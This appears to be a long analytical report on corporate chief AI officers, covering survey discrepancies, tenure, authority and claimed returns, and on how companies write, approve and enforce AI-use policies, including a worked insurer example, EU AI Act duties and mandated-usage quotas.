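Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of a chief AI officer. IBM's November 2026 survey of 1,667 "CAIOs" included chief data and AI officers, heads of AI and "equivalent AI leaders", according to its notes on method. Its survey a year earlier accepted people who ran AI for a single business unit or region. A bank with three regional AI chiefs and nobody above them could therefore appear in IBM's figures, but it has no chief AI officer as Schmitt or ProfessionLens defines the role. Hayer (2026), in *What the CAIO wave signals for UK companies yet to follow suit*, reports that nearly half of Britain's biggest companies have appointed "dedicated AI leaders", a similarly broad phrase that covers many people who are not chief officers.

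IBM is itself a borderline case. When IBM's own writers asked Joanne Wright, its nearest equivalent to a chief AI officer, whether she held that role in practice, she answered "Yes and no." A chief executive with a colleague like Wright could honestly say either that the company has a chief AI officer or that it doesn't.

Survey answers from chief executives may also be unreliable, because they don't check titles against company records and may prefer to look well organised. Some of the answers in *Rewiring the C-suite* look too agreeable. Every chief executive who had a chief AI officer expected that officer's influence to grow by 2030, and the chief executives expected the influence of every other senior role to grow as well. Authority over a given decision is limited, so these roles can't all gain influence unless someone outside the executive team loses some.

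Firm size explains less of the gap between IBM's survey and other counts than one might expect. Larger firms appoint AI executives more often. In Schmitt's statistical model of 6,801 American firms, each unit of firm size (the natural logarithm of assets) multiplies the odds of a first appointment by 1.60, so a firm with ten times the assets has about three times the odds. IBM's respondents run big organisations, so it is unfair to compare them with The Official Board's 45,000 companies, many of which have revenue of a few hundred million dollars. But Fortune 500 companies are at least as large as IBM's typical respondent, and only 11% of them have a chief AI officer, even counting hybrid titles. If that census had missed two out of every three officers, the true rate would still be about 32%.

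The databases miss some people. A search for "AI" won't find a chief data officer who also runs AI but whose title never changed. New appointments take time to appear, and smaller private companies may never appear. At the end of 2025 Schmitt's data contained 90 organisations with a dedicated officer, while The Official Board had already found 286 two months earlier. The Official Board's own charts also look incomplete. It counts about 14,000 digital, data and AI leaders across 45,000 companies, which is about 0.3 per company, yet it gives an average of 1.5. That average makes sense only if it leaves out the companies with none. Roughly four companies in five would then have no such leader on their chart, which is hard to believe of firms this large.

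Surveys and databases also disagree about chief data officers, an older role that is widely accepted as common. JD Supra's *The State of AI*, which summarizes a yearly survey of nearly 110 Fortune 1000 companies and global brands, reports that 90% have one. In Schmitt's American data, which cover firms of all sizes from 2016 to 2025, only 3% of the yearly records show a chief data or chief digital officer. The two samples differ a great deal in size and period, but the survey gives the higher figure, as with AI officers. This suggests that surveys of this kind attract companies that already have the role and that databases record too few of these officers.

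About one in ten of the largest American companies has an executive with AI in a chief-level title, and the true figure is probably somewhat higher. IBM's 76% is better understood as the share of chief executives who think somebody senior has the job.

### The rise since 2022

IBM says the share of organisations with a chief AI officer rose from 26% in 2025 to 76% in 2026, and its 2025 study gives 11% for 2023, but the three figures come from different sources. The 11% comes from a magazine article of November 2023. The 26% comes from IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), for which researchers contacted more than 2,300 organisations to find AI chiefs to interview. They got 624 respondents, which is 26% of 2,400, so the 26% looks like the share of organisations that passed the screening question. The 76% comes from a separate sample of chief executives. Much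 of the threefold rise in one year may therefore come from the difference in how the two samples were chosen.

Counts that use the same method throughout also rise steeply, so the growth is real. Schmitt's database shows fewer than ten organisations with a chief-level AI executive before 2020, 29 in 2022 and 258 by August 2026. Appointment announcements and mentions of the title in American regulatory filings, which Schmitt took from other databases, also rise from 2023. The Official Board found that the number of senior AI roles of all kinds grew sixfold between June 2024 and October 2025, or about 12% a month. It extends that rate to predict more than 9,000 vice presidents of AI on executive committees by early 2027, but few titles keep growing that fast once the most eager companies have filled them.

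In Schmitt's model, technology companies have about five times the odds of other firms of appointing their first AI executive, and firms that already have a chief data or chief digital officer have 2.5 times the odds of those that don't. Banks, insurers and drug companies often appear among the adopters, but regulated firms are no more likely to appoint an AI executive once the model accounts for size and industry. Appointments are rare in any one year, with only 70 in the model's 48,882 yearly records (0.14%), so even with five times the odds, most technology firms don't have an AI executive.

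### How long they stay

Schmitt finds that the median time in the job is 37 months for dedicated chief AI officers and 48 months for those with hybrid titles when the calculation includes officers still in post. If it counts only officers who have already left, the median falls to 16 months, which seems to support a 2025 *Forbes* article's claim that chief AI officer positions "frequently dissolve within two years".

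The lower figure is misleading because it includes only people who have left, and the job is so new that anyone appointed in early 2025 who has left must have done so quickly. Someone appointed at the same time who will stay for five years is not yet included in the average.

In an invented example, three of ten officers have left, after 8, 16 and 37 months. The other seven are still in post, having served 5, 12, 20, 24, 28, 30 and 40 months so far. The median tenure of the three who left is 16 months. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Schmitt uses and which medical researchers use to estimate survival, includes all ten. For each departure, it calculates the share who stayed among the officers who had served at least that long. It then multiplies these shares together.

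| Month of departure | Officers who had served that long | Share who stayed | Estimated share still in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 16 | 7 | 6/7 | 76% |
| 37 | 2 | 1/2 | 38% |

The estimated median tenure is 37 months, when the share of officers still in post first falls below half. The estimate counts every officer for as long as they have served, including the seven who haven't left.

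The last step in the table depends on two people, and the real figure has a similar weakness. Anyone who had served 37 months by August 2026 took the job by July 2023, before most companies had thought of creating it. These early appointees may not resemble later ones. Only 43 of the 177 dedicated appointments in Schmitt's data had ended. The finding that 74% of dedicated officers were still in post after 24 months is more reliable, because many more people have served that long. This means that at most about a quarter of the positions could have disappeared within two years.

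BoardEx may miss some departures or record them late, which would make tenures look longer than they are. In August 2026 it listed no one in a chief-level AI role at 52 of the 310 organisations that had previously had one. Some may have abolished the post, while others may have a successor whom BoardEx has not recorded.

### What power they have

IBM's 2025 study reported that 61% of chief AI officers controlled their organisation's AI budget. In IBM's November 2026 survey, 18% of AI leaders said they had full control over AI investment decisions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2026 group included heads of AI, who tend to be more junior, and the questions differed. An officer can control a $20 million AI budget and still have no say when the claims department spends $30 million of its own on AI, or when the chief executive halves the next year's budget.

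BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. Of the chief executives, 72% named themselves as the main decision-maker on AI, and half believed that their own job depended on it, according to BCG's announcement. Chief executives who believe this are unlikely to hand over the largest decisions, even if they appoint a chief AI officer.

Sources differ on how senior chief AI officers are. IBM's 2025 study found that 57% reported to the chief executive or the board. The Official Board's charts show nearly a third of digital, data and AI leaders reporting directly to the chief executive, though many people in that group have no AI in their title. Schmitt found that the BoardEx database classes only 10% of dedicated appointments as board-level. Another database, Execucomp, covers the executives whose pay American listed companies must disclose, usually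 the five most senior or best paid. In its entire history, only nine of those executives' titles mention AI. Pay is an imperfect measure of influence, but a company that thought its AI chief as important as its finance chief would probably pay them similarly.

If only 18% of AI leaders control investment decisions, probably no more than about one in five meets all of Schmitt's conditions for an effective chief AI officer.

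IBM recommends a weaker role than Schmitt does. *Rewiring the C-suite* advises chief executives to give the officer authority over AI priorities, standards and the points at which projects receive money, while department heads remain accountable for business results. The officer could then refuse a second round of funding to a claims project whose error rate had not fallen. Such refusals seem to be uncommon. In the November survey, only 31% of AI leaders said that clear thresholds for stopping a project were critical to success. 29% said their organisation adjusted quickly when results pointed to a better use of money or staff, and 40% said that people discussed the decision but put off acting on it.

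The remaining authority is scattered, and many executives cannot say who holds it. In a June study by IBM (2026) of 2,000 senior technology executives, two-thirds of the CIOs and CTOs said they were accountable for AI systems that they did not fully control. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, in which 37% called the ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports the same confusion among top executives. Only 61% of AI leaders told IBM that their organisation had clearly defined AI decision rights and applied them consistently.

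### What companies announce

Companies rarely describe the job as controlling risk. Schmitt collected 141 announcements of AI appointments, 121 for dedicated posts and 20 for hybrid ones, and searched them for words linked to the five functions that the theory assigns to AI leadership. Value creation appeared in 83%, integration across the company in 72%, strategy in 70%, change leadership in 55%, and governance and risk in 23%. With 141 announcements, chance could move the last figure by about seven percentage points either way, much less than the gap between it and the other four.

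The keywords may exaggerate the emphasis on value creation, however. Schmitt's list for value creation includes "growth", "product" and "customer", which appear in almost any corporate announcement, sometimes in the paragraph describing what the company sells, while "compliance" is less likely to appear by accident. Schmitt treats all the shares as upper limits because a word in the officer's biography counts as much as one in the job description. Announcements are also written for investors and customers, and a company might give its officer strict duties over risk without advertising them.

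IBM's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle*, which draws on interviews with chief AI officers, is consistent with the announcements. It found that the officers gave low priority to some of the hardest AI tasks, and it recommended that they help with ethics and governance even where they don't consider these their direct responsibility. If the officer isn't doing this work, the company needs to know which other executive is responsible for it.

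### Whether companies with an officer do better

The best-known evidence that the role helps comes from IBM. In its 2025 study, organisations with a chief AI officer got a 10% greater return on their AI spending and were 24% more likely to say they beat their competitors at innovation. IBM reported a 5% higher return in a 2026 article that gives neither the sample nor the method. The second figure may be lower only because the two studies compared different organisations.

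Even at face value, these gains are small. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on AI and earns a 20% return, or $20 million. If "10% greater" means a tenth more, the officer adds $2 million, and a 5% gain adds $1 million. The average officer in IBM's 2025 study had a team of five. If the officer and team cost $2.5 million a year, the post pays for itself only when AI spending exceeds $125 million with the 10% gain, or $250 million with the 5% gain, unless the reported return already includes their cost.

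It is also unclear how IBM worked out returns for the organisations without AI chiefs in this comparison, because the published method for the 2025 study describes a survey of 624 AI chiefs. The respondents had reasons to report good results from their own work. Many could not have measured those results, since 68% said they started AI projects even when they could not assess the effects.

Even if the 10% difference is accurate, it could exist without the officers having any effect. Suppose technology companies earn 24% on their AI spending and other companies earn 18%, whether or not they have a chief AI officer. Suppose also that technology companies make up two-thirds of the companies with an officer and one-third of those without. Companies with an officer would then average 22% and those without would average 20%, which is a 10% greater return. Schmitt's model shows that technology firms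 are in fact much more likely to appoint a chief AI officer. Size, existing data teams and a chief executive who is keen on AI could all have the same effect.

Causation could also run the other way, because a company whose first AI projects go well has more projects to manage and more reason to hire someone to manage them. Reverse causation would help explain another IBM result, that officers who run a centralised or hub-and-spoke operation report a 36% higher return than those who run a decentralised one. In IBM's data, 40% of organisations still piloting AI in one function were decentralised, compared with 10% of those that had spread it across the business. Organisations past the pilot stage would probably report better returns under any structure.

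### The "high-impact" officers

IBM's November 2026 study identifies a group of "high-impact" officers, who report that 63% of their AI projects deliver measurable business results, compared with 43% for everyone else. They also report that 49% of their pilots reach daily use, compared with 33%, and that they spread a successful project across the company in eight months rather than 13.5.

IBM describes these as officers whose organisations report stronger results. If IBM chose them for their results, a gap in results is inevitable. If 1,000 equally good officers each ran ten projects with a 50% chance of success, about 170 of them would have seven or more successes by luck alone. In this "high-impact" group, an average of 74% of projects would succeed, against 45% for the rest, which is a wider gap than IBM found.

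IBM may instead have chosen the group by how its members manage AI. In the group, 96% say they stop or cut projects that fail to deliver, even when a senior colleague backs them, compared with 46% of the others, and 94% use business results to decide which projects get more money. Such close agreement would be surprising unless those answers helped define the group. If they did, the finding is more interesting, because it links better results to a specific habit, ending weak projects early. But stopping weak projects also raises the success rate of those that remain. An officer who starts ten projects, five of them good, and cancels three of the bad ones can report a 71% success rate, or five out of seven. One who cancels nothing has the same five successes but reports 50%.

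The practice may still be worth copying, because cancelled projects stop costing money. A CIO or a council can cancel a project just as well as a chief AI officer can. IBM's article on the returns from the role similarly attributes better outcomes to how a company organises and governs AI rather than to the title of the person in charge.

### Futurum's maturity ranking and the sellers' interests

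Futurum (2026), a technology research and advisory company, surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI in large organisations. It found that organisations with a chief AI officer were nearly three times as likely to reach the top of its five stages of AI maturity. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean roughly 30% against 10% or 3% against 1%. Futurum also argues that governance and leadership separate mature organisations from the others. If its stages give credit for having governance and leadership in place, appointing a chief AI officer would itself help a company reach a higher stage, and the finding would partly reflect how Futurum defines maturity.

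Futurum and IBM both sell to companies that use AI. *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* opens with an advertisement for IBM's AI services. Its co-sponsor, the Dubai Future Foundation, also promoted the chief AI officer role, and one of the report's authors, from the foundation, was overseeing the selection of chief AI officers across Dubai's government. *Rewiring the C-suite* tells chief executives who lack an AI chief to "appoint one now", but its notes on method, near the end, correctly describe the findings as associations and "directional insights, not causal relationships", which weakens the advice.

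When a company has something to sell, that affects which comparisons it runs and which results it puts in the headline. Its figures can still be accurate, but outsiders have a reason to ask for the underlying data.

### What a convincing test would need

Independent research on older executive posts offers some indirect evidence. Schmitt cites a 2026 study by Gao, Wattal and Thatcher, which found that companies with a chief information security officer in the top management team can innovate more, partly because the officer reduces strategic risk. That benefit depends on the officer being in the top team, and few AI officers seem to be.

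Researchers can also use share prices, through an event study. They compare the change in a company's share price on the day of an announcement with the change they would expect from the market's movement. If the market rises 0.5% and a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, its expected rise is 0.6%. If the shares rise 0.9%, the unexplained 0.3% may reflect what investors think of the news. Share prices move for many reasons, so one company's result is not informative on its own, and researchers average over many announcements.

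A study of share-price reactions could use Schmitt's 141 dated announcements, but its estimate of the average effect would be imprecise. If a typical share price moves about 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the average over 141 announcements has a standard error of about 0.17%, and only an effect above roughly 0.33% could be distinguished from chance. For a company worth $20 billion that is $66 million, a lot to expect from one appointment. Companies also tend to announce new executives alongside other news, such as a reorganisation. Even a clear rise would show only that investors liked the announcement, as they did with many digital strategies that later failed.

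Comparing companies over time would give better evidence of whether chief AI officers help. Researchers could follow firms that appointed an officer in 2024 and similar firms that appointed one in 2026, and compare how their results changed in between. Because both groups eventually wanted an AI chief, this would remove some of the difference between keen and reluctant companies. The researchers would first have to check that the two groups' results followed similar trends before 2024. They would also need to know what each officer could decide, because averaging officers who control budgets with officers who have only a title could hide a real benefit.

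IBM's survey shows that some companies already have AI chiefs for single business units, so a large group could test their effect by random assignment. A conglomerate with 40 similar units could appoint AI chiefs in 20 of them, chosen at random, this year and in the rest next year. It could then compare outcomes closely tied to the job, such as how many AI tools staff still use after twelve months and how long it takes to switch one off. This would show whether a unit benefits from having someone in charge of AI. It would show much less about the value of an officer for the whole company, whose main purpose is to settle conflicts between units and make each unit bear the risks it creates for the others.

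The strongest argument for having a chief AI officer is that the officer might prevent failures, but this is also the hardest benefit to measure. If each of the 127 organisations with a dedicated officer would otherwise have a 5% chance a year of a serious AI failure, there would be about six failures a year among them. If the officers halved the risk, there would be about three, and a difference that small in one year could easily be luck. Researchers would need several years of records from companies that had agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure and were willing to report it.

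## How executives write and enforce AI policy

A chief AI officer or a council reaches most employees only through a written policy. Companies write some rules that limit the use of AI and others that require it, and they sometimes count how often employees use it. Lawyers and security staff usually write the limits, while chief executives usually announce the requirements, so the two can clash. For example, the legal department may forbid employees to enter customer records into an AI assistant, while the chief executive's office requires everyone to send it 200 queries a month.

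### Who writes the rules and who signs them

The legal department usually drafts the limits on AI use with security, data protection and human resources. Legal lists the laws and client contracts the company must follow. Security traces where each tool sends data. Human resources decides what happens to employees who break the rules, because otherwise the policy can't be enforced. The draft then goes to the AI council, where business units can point out rules that would stop their work. Crawford, the adviser to CIOs, told IBM that such councils should care about outcomes rather than appearances. The chief executive signs the final text because it binds departments that answer to neither the lawyers nor the CIO.

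The board rarely approves individual tools, but it decides how much risk the company may take and, usually through its audit or risk committee, asks executives to show that they are staying within that limit. Directors have a legal reason to ask, because in Delaware, where most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up reporting on the company's central legal risks. The state's courts established that duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case and extended it to senior officers in a 2023 ruling on McDonald's. The number of licences in use is a very poor measure of risk, so a useful report to the committee instead lists the riskiest systems, the incidents since the last meeting and the exceptions that executives granted.

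Works councils, which represent employees inside companies in much of Europe, sometimes have a legal say in AI policy. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance, and most business AI tools record who asked what. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected one works council's attempt to block a company's ChatGPT rules, because staff used private accounts and the employer could not see their activity. A company that pays for licences that come with a usage dashboard would have a much weaker case. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than it does. Unions can also bargain over AI, and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract bars Hollywood studios from requiring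 writers to use it.

Some chief executives issue AI policy directly to staff. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, emailed all staff its rule on AI use on 20 March 2025 and published the email soon afterwards because he believed somebody was leaking it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*. Limits on AI use take longer to write than an email like that because each one has to work in every department.

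### What the limits cover

An AI policy starts with a list of approved tools. Samsara, a technology company with 4,100 employees, authorises Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and the coding agent Cursor (Kell, 2026, *CIOs and CTOs spent years lauding AI*). A list that includes the tools staff would choose is easier to enforce than one with a single unpopular product. It also costs more, so Samsara tracks its AI spending daily and caps usage for some non-technical employees, but lets research and development staff use more.

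Companies can control AI spending without setting limits for each employee. At Docusign, which makes electronic-signature software, coding agents used to read the whole code base before each task. Docusign changed the default so that the agents read only the relevant part, and token use fell by almost half. Yum Brands, which owns KFC and Taco Bell, asks department heads to manage AI spending as they manage headcount.

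The policy then has to match tools to data. Most companies already sort their data into classes for security purposes, so the AI policy can reuse them. An insurer's version might look like this:

| Class of data | Example | Public chatbot | Company's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Published prices | Yes | Yes |
| Internal | Draft budgets, meeting notes | No | Yes |
| Personal | Customers' names and addresses | No | Yes, for the case in hand |
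| Sensitive | Medical files | No | Only in a tool approved for that purpose |

A company that requires a person to review AI output needs to define the review, because a clerk who glances at a letter and clicks "send" has, in a sense, reviewed it. A better rule requires more checking when a mistake could do more harm. Reading through an internal summary is enough, but before sending a letter that refuses a claim, the clerk opens the medical report and confirms the reason given.

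Disclosure rules, which require staff to tell readers that AI helped with a document, can penalize honest employees. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments, led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted employees who had not used AI 68% of the time and those who had used it 24% of the time. A manager in a real office could read the report, which might narrow the gap. Still, an employee who follows a blanket disclosure rule probably loses some trust that a colleague who ignores it keeps. Companies can reduce this penalty by asking for disclosure only where the reader would act differently, such as in a court filing, and by asking authors to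 state what they checked.

The policy should give each AI agent its own login and permissions, so that the company can tell from its logs whether the agent or an employee acted. The logs should record the request, the model version, the documents the agent read and the steps it took. This lets the company reconstruct a mistake months later, but it also creates another copy of sensitive data and lets managers monitor staff.

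The remaining clauses cover exceptions and breaches. The policy should name who may grant exceptions and give each one an end date, or temporary permissions will last for years. Employees will also paste things like a client's contract into a public chatbot by accident. The company wants to hear about it within the hour, while it can still ask the supplier to delete the text. Staff learn to keep quiet if the policy promises discipline for every breach, so many security teams treat honest mistakes that are reported promptly more gently than mistakes that employees hide.

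### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical German insurer has a team of 40 assessors who handle 12,000 disability claims a year. A typical file holds 80 pages of doctors' letters and test results, and an assessor spends about an hour reading it. The team wants an AI assistant that summarizes each file in two pages, with page references. The assessor would still decide the claim.

At intake, the head of claims fills in a form that asks what the tool is for, who will use it, what data it needs, which decisions depend on it and how the team would work without it. The head of claims also becomes the tool's named owner, so that someone is responsible for noticing if it gets worse.

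The insurer sorts requests for AI tools into three risk tiers by the worst plausible result. Tools that use no personal data and affect no customers can go ahead immediately under the standing policy. A department head and the security team decide on middle-tier requests within two weeks. The council decides on the top tier, which includes requests involving medical files that affect payments.

The lawyers also check the request against the EU's list of high-risk uses. In insurance, the Act's list covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, which is narrower than the general mention of insurance in an overview by Cooley, a law firm. A summary that helps to settle a claim falls outside this category. The tool could become high-risk if the underwriters, who set prices, began using the summaries, so the lawyers write a ban on that use into the approval.

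**Data check.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data extra protection, and the insurer has to assess the risks in writing before processing it on this scale. The data protection officer asks whether the assistant needs everything in the file. It doesn't need the customer's name or policy number, so software removes both before the file leaves the insurer's systems. German criminal law also punishes staff of private health, accident and life insurers who reveal customers' secrets, so if that law covers these policies, the insurer must bind the supplier to secrecy.

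**Vendor terms.** The contract bars the supplier from training models on the files and requires it to delete them within 30 days. The supplier must give notice before it replaces the model, since the insurer can learn little about the new model from a test of the old one. Since January 2025, another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required insurers to include terms such as audit rights and an exit plan in contracts for important technology services.

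In the pilot, the team runs the assistant on 300 closed files for which two experienced assessors have listed the facts that mattered. If the assistant leaves an important fact out of six summaries, or 2%, that rate would produce 240 flawed summaries a year. Assessors are supposed to catch these omissions, so the insurer tests them too, by planting 100 omissions in summaries. The assessors find 60. If they do as well with real omissions, they would miss 96 flawed summaries a year, or 0.8% of claims.

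Whether 0.8% is acceptable depends on how often assessors miss an important fact when they read the whole file themselves. The assistant reduces errors if assessors miss one in 3% of claims, but adds errors if they miss one in 0.3%. Many companies would skip this comparison because it means testing their own staff. Even if a test found no flawed summaries in 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since a 1% rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

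**Approval.** The council approves the assistant for 12 months, for this team and this purpose only. The works council signs an agreement that lets managers use the logs to trace errors but not to rank assessors. The chief risk officer signs to take responsibility for the error rate, and the head of claims signs to take responsibility for the work. The board's risk committee sees the tool on its next list of high-risk systems and may ask about it but doesn't vote.

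**Monitoring.** Each month an experienced assessor checks 100 random summaries. If the true error rate is 2%, the assessor would find six or more flawed summaries in about 1.5% of months, or roughly once in five years. If the rate rose to 8%, the same check would find at least six in the first month about 82% of the time. Six is therefore a sensible threshold for an alarm. A threshold of three would trigger false alarms in about a third of months, and people would soon ignore them.

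Under its terms, the approval ends if a month's sample contains six flawed summaries, the model changes without notice, information leaks, or the underwriters use the assistant. Either the head of claims or the chief risk officer can switch the assistant off the same day without asking the council. Assessors then go back to reading whole files, which works only if the insurer has kept enough staff. If it had cut the team from 40 to 25 because the assistant saved time, switching it off would leave thousands of customers waiting, and managers would hesitate to do it.

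### What NIST, ISO and the EU add

The insurer could invent this procedure without outside help. Outside frameworks supply a checklist, a way to convince customers and, in Europe, legal force.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, has no certification, and is divided into four parts. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers each system's purpose and setting, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers responses to risks. At the insurer, the tiers belong to "govern", the intake form to "map", the pilot to "measure" and the monthly alarm to "manage". Each company sets its own numerical limits, so two firms can both follow the framework while one accepts ten times as many errors as the other.

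ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, is a standard against which outside auditors can certify companies. A company must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself, and have top management review the results. It must also work through a list of recommended controls and justify any it leaves out. Certification is useful mainly to suppliers, who can show customers the certificate instead of answering a separate questionnaire from each one. It is evidence that a company has a process and follows it, but a certified company's AI systems can still perform poorly.

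The EU's AI Act of 2024 is law, and it applies to companies that use AI as well as to those that make it. The text of the duties on users of high-risk systems is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Companies must:

- follow the supplier's instructions, and give human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- use relevant and representative input data, where they control it;
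- monitor the system, suspend it if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents at once;
- keep the logs for at least six months;
- tell employees and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell the people whose cases it helps to decide.

If the underwriters at the hypothetical insurer started using the summaries, most of this would already be in place. Financial companies meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules. The insurer would also have to assess the effect on customers' fundamental rights before the first use. Since the 2026 amendments, it may refer to its data protection assessment there instead of repeating it.

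These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have not taken effect, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards, without which companies could not have known how to prove that they complied. Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but few companies should count on this because language models change so often. The AI Act's separate duty to build staff's AI literacy has applied since February 2025.

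Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that helps decide promotions or evaluates how people work. A simple log-in counter is probably not an AI system. But an employer that used a language model to read and score employees' queries would probably be running a high-risk system, and all the duties above would apply from December 2027.

### Enforcement, and the trouble with queues

A company can enforce some limits with software, such as by blocking unapproved websites on its laptops, making staff log in through company accounts, and stopping them from pasting text that looks like a medical record. IBM calls the broader version of this "orchestration-led governance", in which the company builds its rules into the systems that run its models and agents instead of relying on teams to interpret a document correctly. According to IBM's survey of 2,000 organisations, those that work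 this way report 29% lower losses from AI irregularities and a 20% higher return, and are more than twice as likely to know about all the AI they have.

The last of these results is nearly true by definition, since a company can't build rules into systems it doesn't know about. The others come from comparing organisations that differ in many ways, and IBM sells the software in question. The more useful figure may be the nearly seven in ten executives who admitted they could not see all the AI their teams use. Rules about unseen tools work only if employees choose to follow them. Even strict blocking only covers the company's own equipment, so an employee can still photograph a screen with a phone.

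Evidence on how firms discipline employees over AI use is mostly anecdotal. Tangermann reports that the head of a recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them, and that another chief executive threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text. Such bans are hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell a lightly edited AI message from a bland one written by a person, so they probably work by making people embarrassed to send AI text.

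The main objection to strict approval is that slow queues push staff towards unapproved tools. Suppose a council can decide eight requests a month and receives twelve. The backlog grows by four a month, so after a year 48 requests are waiting and a new one will take six months. An employee with a report due on Friday will not wait that long when a free chatbot is available. The company then has no data check, contract or log for that use, which leaves it worse off than if it had approved the request without review. Delays are common, since 75% of AI leaders in IBM's November 2026 survey reported that governance slowed them down.

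Defenders of approval reply that the queue comes from sending everything to the council. If nine of the twelve requests are low-risk and standing rules settle those the same day, the council has only three to decide. Companies can also give everyone a good general assistant before they start refusing special requests. This reply is convincing for ordinary office work but weaker for cases like the medical files, where the checks take months for good reasons and no substitute exists in the meantime. However, high demand for AI could be causing both the delays and the unapproved use, in which case a faster council would reduce unapproved use less than its critics expect.

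### Rules that require use

Lütke's email to Shopify's staff, reproduced in full in Shopify's *Reflexive AI usage* (2025), is the best-known rule of this kind. He wrote, "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify", and added, "We will add AI usage questions to our performance and peer review questionnaire". Teams "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before asking for more people or money. The rule covers the executive team and sets no minimum number of queries. Colleagues judge how well somebody uses the tools, which is harder to fake than a query count but leaves more room for favouritism.

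By 2026 other large companies were tracking their employees' use of AI. In February Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 staff, began recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. "Use of our key tools will be a visible input to talent discussions", it told associate directors and senior managers in an email about summer promotions, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). The firm targeted senior staff because they had been slower than juniors to adopt the tools. Staff in 12 European countries are exempt, probably because of laws on monitoring employees. Burleigh (2026), in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, reports that KPMG and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, have also tied AI use to careers or pay. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays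 a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

Chinese technology companies have gone further. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* ("AI use enters performance reviews", 2026), from the business site Huxiu, describes a Shenzhen internet company that lowers programmers' quarterly ratings unless AI generates more than 80% of their code. Programmers there post screenshots in a chat group to dispute code that the system has counted as handwritten. Another company requires its designers to make over 40% of their images with AI. This has doubled their workload, because they may generate dozens of versions to get a usable one. Some employees elsewhere pass off plans they wrote themselves as AI output, because their managers would not approve them otherwise.

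The argument for requiring AI use is that most people won't try something new without an incentive, as Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Learning an unfamiliar tool takes time now and helps only later, if at all, so a busy employee can sensibly keep putting it off. A rule makes employees start sooner. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defends even very heavy use, though his example is a single engineer, chosen because he was the best. Bosworth said this engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive.

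Luria also warned that if a company rewards people for using more of something, they will use more of it, whether or not it helps. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Technology workers call the AI version "tokenmaxxing". A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the total would cost more than $60 million. Meta's staff took the leaderboard down after press reports. At Amazon, some employees set agents to do pointless tasks to climb a similar ranking. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about inflating usage to avoid looking like somebody who uses too little AI.

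How a company measures AI use determines how much of it employees can waste. A leaderboard sets no limit, so two rivals can keep using tokens to outrank each other indefinitely. With a quota, the waste stops once employees reach it. A yes-or-no measure, such as whether someone used AI this week, causes almost no waste because one real question satisfies it, but the company learns very little from it.

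### A test of a usage quota

The best evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical device maker with about 9,000 workers that set a quota for AI use and later halved it. In March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. After a month only 14.8% had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the quota once received a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

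The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose by 31 percentage points in one month, to 46% at the end of April, and reached 59.1% by the end of June. This stage has no comparison group, because the order covered the whole company at once, and some of these people would have tried a new tool anyway. Even so, it is hard to attribute such a large jump to anything but the order. About 41% of staff had still never sent a query after three months of a compulsory quota, so local managers must have excused many people, or many people accepted the warning and the fine.

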